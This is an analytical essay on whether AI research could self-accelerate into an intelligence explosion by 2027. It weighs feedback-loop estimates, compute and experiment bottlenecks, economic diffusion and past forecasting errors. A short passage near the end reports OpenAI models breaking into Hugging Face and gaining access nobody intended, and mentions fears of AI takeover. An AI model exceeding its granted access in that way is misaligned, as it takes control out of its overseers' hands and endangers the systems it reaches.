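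Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the usual equation adds up researchers as if they were interchangeable. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as many tasks. A more capable AI can do a larger share of them, and a more efficient AI can use the same chips to do more work on the tasks it has already taken over.

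A runaway loop needs both. If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, research has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If it becomes more capable but no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Full automation is not necessary, because people can concentrate on whatever AI cannot yet do. With unlimited AI help on everything else, research could speed up by a factor of at most

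(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

where h is the share of tasks left to people and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If h is 10% and research needs every task in fixed proportions (σ = 0), the limit is tenfold, as in the earlier calculation for Anthropic's staff. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370-fold. How tightly the last human tasks constrain a company thus depends heavily on a number that nobody knows well.

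Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks. The estimated return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency, which corresponds to r, is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random, progress runs away 49% of the time. The rate of efficiency progress affects this result most. Progress runs away in none of the fifth of simulations where that rate is slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it is fastest.

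This does not mean there is a 49% chance of a singularity in 2027. If the uncertainty about r follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Tadepalli's interval implies only about an 8% chance that r exceeds 2. The simulations also leave out the chips needed for experiments and training runs, so the true odds could be lower. Rapid progress could still be more likely than that, because a company could gain a great deal from the first jump in research effort even if r were below 1.

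Cunningham and colleagues instead tested whether the loop could already sustain itself in September 2026. They multiply r by the percentage increase in research effort from each extra ECI point, and then by 6.5, the number of points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold. With r at 1, the product exceeds 1 only if each point adds at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI may have given researchers no net help. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, each point has added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the 15% threshold.

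They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, so the loop probably fell well short of the threshold on average over those months. But they also think each new point adds more than the last, which an average doesn't show. The threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year while effort triples, r is 2.1 and each point needs to add only about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough.

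Naam is more pessimistic in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to do research autonomously at some point and to become superhuman in fields where a program can check the work, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

### Thorstad's case against Good and Chalmers

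Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument accounts for R in Jones's equation but not b. If better machines are hard enough to find, each generation of machines will make a smaller improvement than the last, however clever it is.

Chalmers tried to fill this gap with his proportionality thesis, which holds that skill at designing intelligent systems always rises in proportion to intelligence. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing helped design the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

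Thorstad makes two objections to Chalmers's comparison, and both are right. First, the comparison comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the same returns will last through many rounds of improvement. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but could not have done his work. The example shows that talent can matter enormously at a particular moment, but not how b behaves later.

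Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. Drug research fits this pattern. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their chips about every two years only by putting far more people and money into research.

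The semiconductor figures are weaker evidence against a runaway loop than they seem. Research effort must have risen about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, to keep progress steady. Over the same 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop a loop. No explosion occurred because the research still depended on people, and doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of chip designers. Automated AI research would remove that particular obstacle.

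In a comment on Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper, Jaime Sevilla says that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth, even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most useful work and people can use the proceeds to pay for more AI. Thorstad replied that diminishing returns are one of five reasons for doubt and were never meant to be decisive, and that people who predict something as extreme as a singularity have to provide strong evidence. This is reasonable, but the evidence has improved since 2024. Tadepalli's measurements put the return on efficiency close to the threshold, which is better evidence than the single anecdote Chalmers had. They justify taking a runaway loop seriously, but they don't show that one is likely.

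Thorstad argues from bottlenecks that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the whole, which is also the reasoning behind the formula for Anthropic's staff. A reader of Harris's summary replied that companies can often get around a shortage. For example, a company that lacks data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. This helps only where one input can replace another, and whether that is true of AI research remains uncertain.

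Physical limits are a stronger argument against continued acceleration over decades than over one year. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. But the world's total AI computing capacity now grows about 3.3-fold a year, because companies buy many more chips. Spending on chips cannot keep growing at the same rate forever, but this does not mean the growth will stop by the end of 2027.

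Thorstad also argues that performance grows more slowly than hardware. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which Thorstad finds implausible.

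*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why the chess result depends on the scale. The standard Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence. The same holds for the ECI. Thorstad is right that nobody should treat a millionfold gain in efficiency as a millionfold gain in intelligence. But the loop in Jones's equation requires only that the same chips produce more research, so efficiency is the right measure for it.

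Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, because they build up over many rounds of improvement. His case is therefore strong against a superintelligence like Chalmers's AI++ in 2027, but much weaker against TED-AI, which only has to match the best experts.

### When there are not enough chips for experiments

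Computing power is the bottleneck that most directly threatens a fast loop. A company uses its chips to run AI researchers, carry out their experiments and train new models, and a chip can do only one of these at a time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs for released models, and the other 90% to experiments and other training. The share of its research compute that OpenAI uses to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

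If AI gives a company a hundred times as many researchers but the company can run no more experiments than before, progress depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At 0, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, just as an extra driver is useless without a car. At high values, a clever enough researcher can work out most results without running the experiment. The next table shows how much research output would grow if the number of experiments stayed fixed, assuming that both inputs start equally important.

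| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as many researchers | 100 times as many | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.7-fold | 5.3-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a shortage of experiments would stop an intelligence explosion almost at once. At 0.8, research could become several times faster before the shortage held it back, which might be enough to reach TED-AI. AI labour could speed up research indefinitely without more chips only if the elasticity were 1 or above.

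Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they later helped to write, calls their findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments need more compute as the largest training runs grow. If small experiments remain informative, a company with three times as many chips can run three times as many experiments. If experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, whose training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, a company that increases its chips 3.3-fold a year can run a fifth to a third fewer experiments each year than the year before.

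Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give some teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either. OpenAI has come close to asking this. Its researchers were willing to give up 30% of their compute or 40% of their staff for the newest models, which suggests that they value a given percentage of compute about 1.4 times as highly as the same percentage of staff. Compute therefore seems important, but not overwhelmingly so. But these answers apply to small changes and may be a poor guide to the effect of a hundredfold increase in AI researchers.

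Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, the company can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. This helps less if researchers always want to test their ideas on the most capable models.

Some software improvements also help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either software quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000, and raising software quality to 1,000 changes nothing until compute also increases. Past progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. But companies may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute each year. Automated researchers with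 a fixed supply of compute could look for other methods.

AI may also speed up only some parts of model development. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute that training needs, and AI reduces one of them to almost zero. Training then becomes at most twice as efficient, and further work on that process gains almost nothing. Some parts can also improve only so far. If a GPU kernel already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, even a perfect kernel would be only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the bottleneck.

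Data could be a bottleneck. Filtering the text used in pre-training probably gives a one-time gain, but companies may be able to automate the creation of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. If that works only where a program can check the answers, the feedback loop could run quickly in programming and mathematics but do little for other skills.

METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes. METR's finding counts against the view that a shortage of chips has already cancelled out AI's help. It is weaker evidence about what happens after full automation, when the balance between AI labour and experiments would be very different.

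### Chips, power and the length of a training run

Companies keep adding computing power, which can sustain rapid growth even if software alone cannot. If r is below 1 but the chips available to AI researchers increase steadily, software in Jones's equation eventually grows exponentially, at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of chips on a logarithmic scale. If chips increase 3.3-fold a year, software also improves 3.3-fold a year when r is 0.5, and about 16-fold when r is 0.7. Automated research could thus lead to steady growth much faster than today's, although it might take years to settle at that rate.

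The supply of chips cannot grow as fast as software can improve, because manufacturers have to build factories, and data centres need land, permits and electricity. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have fallen through in three years, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Higher revenue from better AI helps companies pay for more chips but does not remove these delays. An explosion within 2027 would have to rely mostly on chips that companies already have or have ordered.

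The time needed to train each new model is a separate limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "generation time" for how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. It compares the loop to a microphone near a loudspeaker, where the sound gets louder in steps because it has to travel back to the microphone before it is amplified again. Jones's equation leaves out this delay, so in it every improvement speeds up research immediately.

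The delay between AI generations rules out a mathematical singularity unless it shrinks quickly towards zero. If every generation takes at least a week, only 52 fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Solomonoff's speed explosion, which Chalmers discusses, avoids this limit because each generation of computers halves the time needed to design the next. A real company would eventually be unable to shorten training any further. Growth could still be faster than exponential, with each generation bringing a larger percentage gain than the last.

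Even a delay of a few months makes a large difference over a single year. The loop with r = 2 improves software 68-fold in a year if every advance speeds up research immediately. If research instead speeds up only when a new model arrives, and continues at a constant pace until the next one, the same loop improves software 15-fold with a new model every month and only about 7-fold with one every three months. That is slightly less than the 8-fold gain from ordinary exponential growth that doubles every four months.

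Training a model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson treat this and the cost of experiments as the two main bottlenecks, but conclude that possible workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. A company can instead continue training an existing model, or improve the harness through which the model uses its tools, and some of these changes take far less time than pre-training. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a gap of a month or two between models is already realistic. It is unknown whether such short steps can add as much ability as a new pre-training run.

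*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that once research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits the pace of improvement. It also finds that several organisations sharing improvements could sustain a feedback loop even if none could do so alone. Secrecy between companies would weaken this effect, while published research, staff changing jobs and theft would strengthen it. Estimates of r for one company may therefore be too low for the whole industry.

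## How fast new capability changes the economy and the physical world

If research at an AI company became self-accelerating in 2027, the first effects would appear on the company's own computers. They would reach other people only after someone had built products from the new models and customers had changed how they worked. Physical changes would also require materials, machines and often permits. The intelligence explosion Good described could therefore come years before the break in human affairs that von Neumann had in mind. How many years depends largely on whether AI that can do research would also speed up these later steps.

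### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a long delay in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that AI helps or harms people only when someone uses it, and that several slow steps separate a new ability from its use. The table follows the outline in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

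| Step | What happens | Example | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Innovation | Developers build a product for a particular use | An AI code editor | Models that are capable but unreliable |
| Adoption | People and firms choose to use the product | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn new habits |
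| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to make full use of it | Extreme personalisation | Rules that no single firm can change |

Suppose the four steps take two, two, four and twelve years. An AI that made invention instantaneous would shorten the total only from 20 years to 18.

Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as an example. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine, and gained little. The large gains came after they gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and cities.

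In May, Google demonstrated agents that built an operating system for $916. The demonstration illustrates the gap between a model and a product. Writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the "single prompt" behind it ran to many thousands of lines. Google released neither the prompt nor the code. Toy operating systems are also common student projects, so the agents may have relied on examples from their training data.

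In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied to critics, including Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and was surprised that they had barely mentioned recursive self-improvement. They answered that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so a better technical design cannot remove them. For example, a more capable model does not change a hospital's legal liability. But in a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happened. The concession matters for 2027 because a SAR would create those conditions.

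Narayanan and Kapoor also replied to readers who had become more sympathetic to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. The two expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep improving rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* likewise argues that no level of ability would have a sudden economic impact. This position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how people use AI can refute it, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis cannot.

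### The weak-link argument

Economists reach a similar conclusion by treating production as a chain of tasks. The slow steps limit the output of the whole chain, as they do in AI research. If AI eliminates 90 of the 100 hours of work needed for each order, a firm can fill at most ten times as many orders, even if all its staff move to the remaining tasks.

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. They found that bottlenecks could hold growth down, but that it could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how large the effect of the weak links might be. Let s be the share of the economy's costs that goes to the tasks AI takes over, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI becomes infinitely productive at those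 tasks and all other work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which makes tasks poor substitutes for each other. Their formula leaves out any benefit from people and machines moving to the tasks that AI cannot do. If all of them moved and were just as productive there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ). The table compares the two cases.

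| What AI takes over | Output if other work stays the same | Output if people and machines move |
|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.9% more | 2.9% more |
| Half of all labour (one third of the economy) | 19% more | 78% more |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7 times as much | 27 times as much |

Over a single year, the middle column is the better guide, because a programmer cannot become a nurse or an electrician in a few months. Over decades, the last column may be closer, and its gains are large. The result depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.5, if AI took over half of all labour, output would rise by 50% even if no workers changed jobs, and at σ = 1 the formula has no upper limit.

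Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, allowing automation to speed up research and further automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in US income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. This second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, which is faster than the American economy has grown since.

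The simulations rely on uncertain historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a step they call "heroic". The simulations also assume that automation advances gradually, which people who expect an intelligence explosion deny. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios it discusses. Because that forecast is for 2040, the disagreement is little help in predicting what will happen by 2027.

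Past technologies support the economists' caution. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) recounts that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the growth rate did not rise. This record is strong evidence that one cheap input cannot transform an economy by itself, but weaker evidence about AI that could replace people in nearly every task, which no earlier technology could do.

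### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year and proposes a way to check for one in economic statistics. Whether information technology could cause such growth depends on how easily information can replace labour, energy and materials. If it can replace them easily, spending moves towards the fastest-improving input and growth keeps accelerating. If it can't, the slower-improving inputs limit growth. Nordhaus gives food as an example of something information can't replace.

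In one simulation, Nordhaus assumes an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital, because total income grows much faster than labour's share shrinks.

Nordhaus looked for six signs of such a process in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

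| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous; the estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No; it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Yes, but it would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Yes, but it would take over a century to reach 80% |
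| Official statistics are missing a surge in productivity | No sign of one outside information technology |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the point where capital's share of income reaches 80%. He published the final version in 2021, before ChatGPT, but we can partly update the third test with Jones and Tonetti's data. In American private business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate it would reach 80% around 2120, slightly later than Nordhaus projected.

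These tests are good at detecting a gradual approach to a singularity across the whole economy. They would give little warning of a sudden one, because they extend past trends in a straight line and an intelligence explosion would break those trends. Nordhaus also explains that past trends might mislead because labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none.

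### Growth, jobs and revenue in 2026

The American economy looked fairly ordinary in 2026. Summarising an essay by the writer Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in May that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Thompson gives radiologists as an example. In November unemployment was 4.0%, but hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*.

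Growth in output is roughly the sum of growth in hours worked and growth in output per hour. If output has grown at an average rate and employment has not collapsed, productivity cannot have risen at anything like the rate Nordhaus's definition requires. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts of smaller effects over the coming decade. In one, AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and in the other it adds about 0.7. Even the higher figure would be difficult to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation in a single year's data.

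Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. The layoff count could be too high, because blaming AI makes a company look better than admitting that sales fell, or too low, because it leaves out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI.

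Marcus quotes a Wall Street Journal report from the summer in which some executives said they needed more people because of AI's costs and limitations, and others wanted to rehire staff they had laid off. This is evidence that managers overestimated what the AI of the time could do in their firms, but it doesn't show that later models would fail in the same jobs.

The revenue of AI companies has grown far faster than the economy. Todd prefers revenue to most benchmarks because customers are unlikely to keep paying for something useless. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew fast enough to multiply 81-fold in a year, a pace Todd thought the company could not sustain with the chips available. In October, Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

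If that figure rose eightfold in a year and all of the extra $700 billion counted as new American output, it would add a little over 2 percentage points to growth in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. Growth of 20% would require about $6 trillion. The calculation overstates the effect in one way, since many customers are abroad and some would spend less on other things, but it leaves out whatever customers produce with the AI beyond what they pay for it. Revenue can therefore show that AI is useful and spreading quickly, but an economic singularity would have to appear in the output of AI's customers.

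None of these figures could rule out a singularity in AI research. If a company replaced 10,000 researchers with AI, the change would directly affect less than 0.01% of the American workforce. Official statistics also arrive late. The first estimate of economic growth in the last quarter of 2027 will not appear until 2028.

### Why adoption could be faster this time

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. ChatGPT's growth is evidence against the first claim. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. People use it on phones and computers they already own, whereas a household in the 1990s had to buy an expensive PC to use the internet.

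Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people don't necessarily use the AI they have access to. Almost a year after OpenAI began offering reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. These numbers are old, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that GPT-5 greatly increased the use of reasoning by choosing it automatically. That counts partly against their argument, because a product change removed a delay that had seemed to come from users' habits.

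More capable AI might remove other delays in the same way. Today a firm has to redesign its work around an agent's weaknesses. An AI that could learn a job the way a new employee does, by reading old files and asking colleagues, would fit into the existing organisation. It could also train the staff and write the software that connects it to the firm's systems. If established firms refused to change, new firms could have AI do most of the work from the start and undercut them on price.

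This argument is plausible for software, marketing and other work that people do on computers, but it requires enough chips and something close to TED-AI rather than a SAR. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that the world's computing power could do the work of only about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. If computing power kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, it could do the work of 330 million a year later, about twice the American workforce, and more efficient software would raise that number. Chips would therefore not prevent large changes in office work, though AI research would compete for them.

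Competition can also cancel out the gains. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in law, faster work on both sides leads to an arms race. If AI lets each side in a lawsuit file ten times as many documents, the lawyers are more productive by one measure, but the case ends no sooner. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while regulation holds back the slowest parts.

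### Robots, laboratories, factories and permits

Physical work can change much less within twelve months. Suppose a company starts 2027 able to make 10,000 capable humanoid robots a year and doubles its rate of production every quarter. It would build 2,500 robots in the first quarter and 20,000 in the last, for a total of 37,500, or about 0.02% of the American workforce. Even a hundred such companies would supply about one robot for every 45 workers. Each company's suppliers of motors, batteries and sensors would also have to expand just as fast.

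Better software could spread more quickly through machines that already exist. A company can give a warehouse robot or a car new abilities overnight if its motors and sensors are good enough. AI could also guide people through unfamiliar repairs by phone, without any robots. But Jones and Tonetti list jobs they expect people to keep for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A forecaster who expects superintelligence soon would reject that timeline, but someone would still have to build the robots before AI could do these jobs.

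Laboratories face a different limit, because they spend much of their time waiting for natural processes, such as cells growing or mice ageing. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, including seven for clinical trials and approval. If AI did everything else instantly, the drug would still take seven years, and no drug invented in 2027 would reach patients that year outside a trial.

The covid-19 vaccines show how much determined governments can speed up this process. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Companies ran several steps at once, and governments paid for production before the trials had finished. Designing the vaccine took almost none of those eleven months, so a superintelligent designer would have saved little time. AI might still have helped to plan the trials and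 the factories.

New factories, power stations and data centres usually take more than a year to plan and build, and local opposition has been blocking some data centres. AI could produce better designs and complete planning applications in hours, but neighbours could still object and concrete would still need time to set. Public institutions can change even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which relies on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the harm in failing to modernise it.

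Over longer periods, technology may overcome physical limits. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed per computation has fallen by a factor of ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. But that decline took about seventy years and many generations of machines and factories.

Economic statistics would understate some of the most valuable changes. If AI led to treatments that gave people several more decades of healthy life, as Conversable Economist suggests it might, the gain could matter more than any increase in output. This could reasonably count as a transformation of human life even if growth never came close to 20%.

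### Dangers that do not wait for adoption

Slow adoption offers much less protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker need not wait for organisations to reorganise their work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may hasten its dangers. A firm has to improve nearly every step of its work to become much more productive, but an attacker needs to break only one. Jones's examples are hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

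The takeover that Christiano fears within a few years would not depend on ordinary customers adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that fear because they distinguish a system's abilities from the power people give it, and think society can keep control by limiting AI's access and strengthening its own defences. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models weakens this argument, because the models gained access that nobody had meant to give them. Marcus answers that a person launched the test without the usual safeguards and that a physical barrier would have stopped the attack.

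An attack on computers can spread quickly because its targets are already connected. A biological attack still requires materials, equipment and someone to do the laboratory work, so an attacker would face some of the physical delays that slow the development of new medicines, but could skip clinical trials.

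## How well past forecasts of rapid AI progress have done

Since AI research began, experts have predicted that machines would match people, and for decades the dates they gave were much too early. Since early 2025, they have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it.

### Predictions that came too early

The researchers who coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College thought ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as language, creativity and self-improvement, according to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. I. J. Good wrote in the same year that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.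 Neither kind of machine was built by the predicted date. Good's forecast was more careful than Simon's because he said only that the event was likely, and events given a 60% chance, for example, should fail to happen four times in ten.

Musk said in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027. The first two predictions were wrong. But over more than five years, his predicted date moved back by only a year or two, so the wait he predicts has become shorter. His forecasts about physical machines have been worse. In 2019 he wrongly predicted that Tesla would have over a million driverless taxis on the road the following year.

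Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within five years. He now calls this "way early" in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He says hospitals did more scans when AI made them cheaper to interpret, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and only read scans. He says AI is now taking over that narrow part of the work. He therefore misjudged hospitals and radiologists more than he misjudged what computers could learn to do.

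Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, says predictions of imminent AGI have been far off, and quotes the writer Casey Mock's view that people who warn of AI catastrophe have nearly always been wrong. That criticism is fair when applied to people who named a year for AGI that has since passed, but forecasts of what models would be able to do have a very different record.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

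In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with what had happened by October. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

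Several of the forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the public.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
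| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April, and 6 seems on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
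| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (the AI 2027 scenario) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion (Todd) | Possibly too high |

Some of these errors look smaller when measured in time. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for 2026 was at least a year late, since models passed that score before the end of 2025. Todd also expected 97% in 2030, and models came close to that more than three years early, so the error was larger for the longer forecast.

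Todd identifies two causes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the ratio of successes to failures. A forecaster who expects another two percentage points each time will fall further behind until scores near the maximum. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and making more accurate forecasts after that.

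Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast. A year before the 2024 survey, researchers had expected such a result to take 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because solving hard problems with known answers seemed a long way from having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the advance, in a forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

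Scoring forecasts before their deadline favours Todd's conclusion. A forecast for the end of 2026 can already prove too low in July, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year ends. The benchmarks also tend to rise together, so the table has fewer independent tests than rows. Neither problem could explain errors as large as those in mathematics. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

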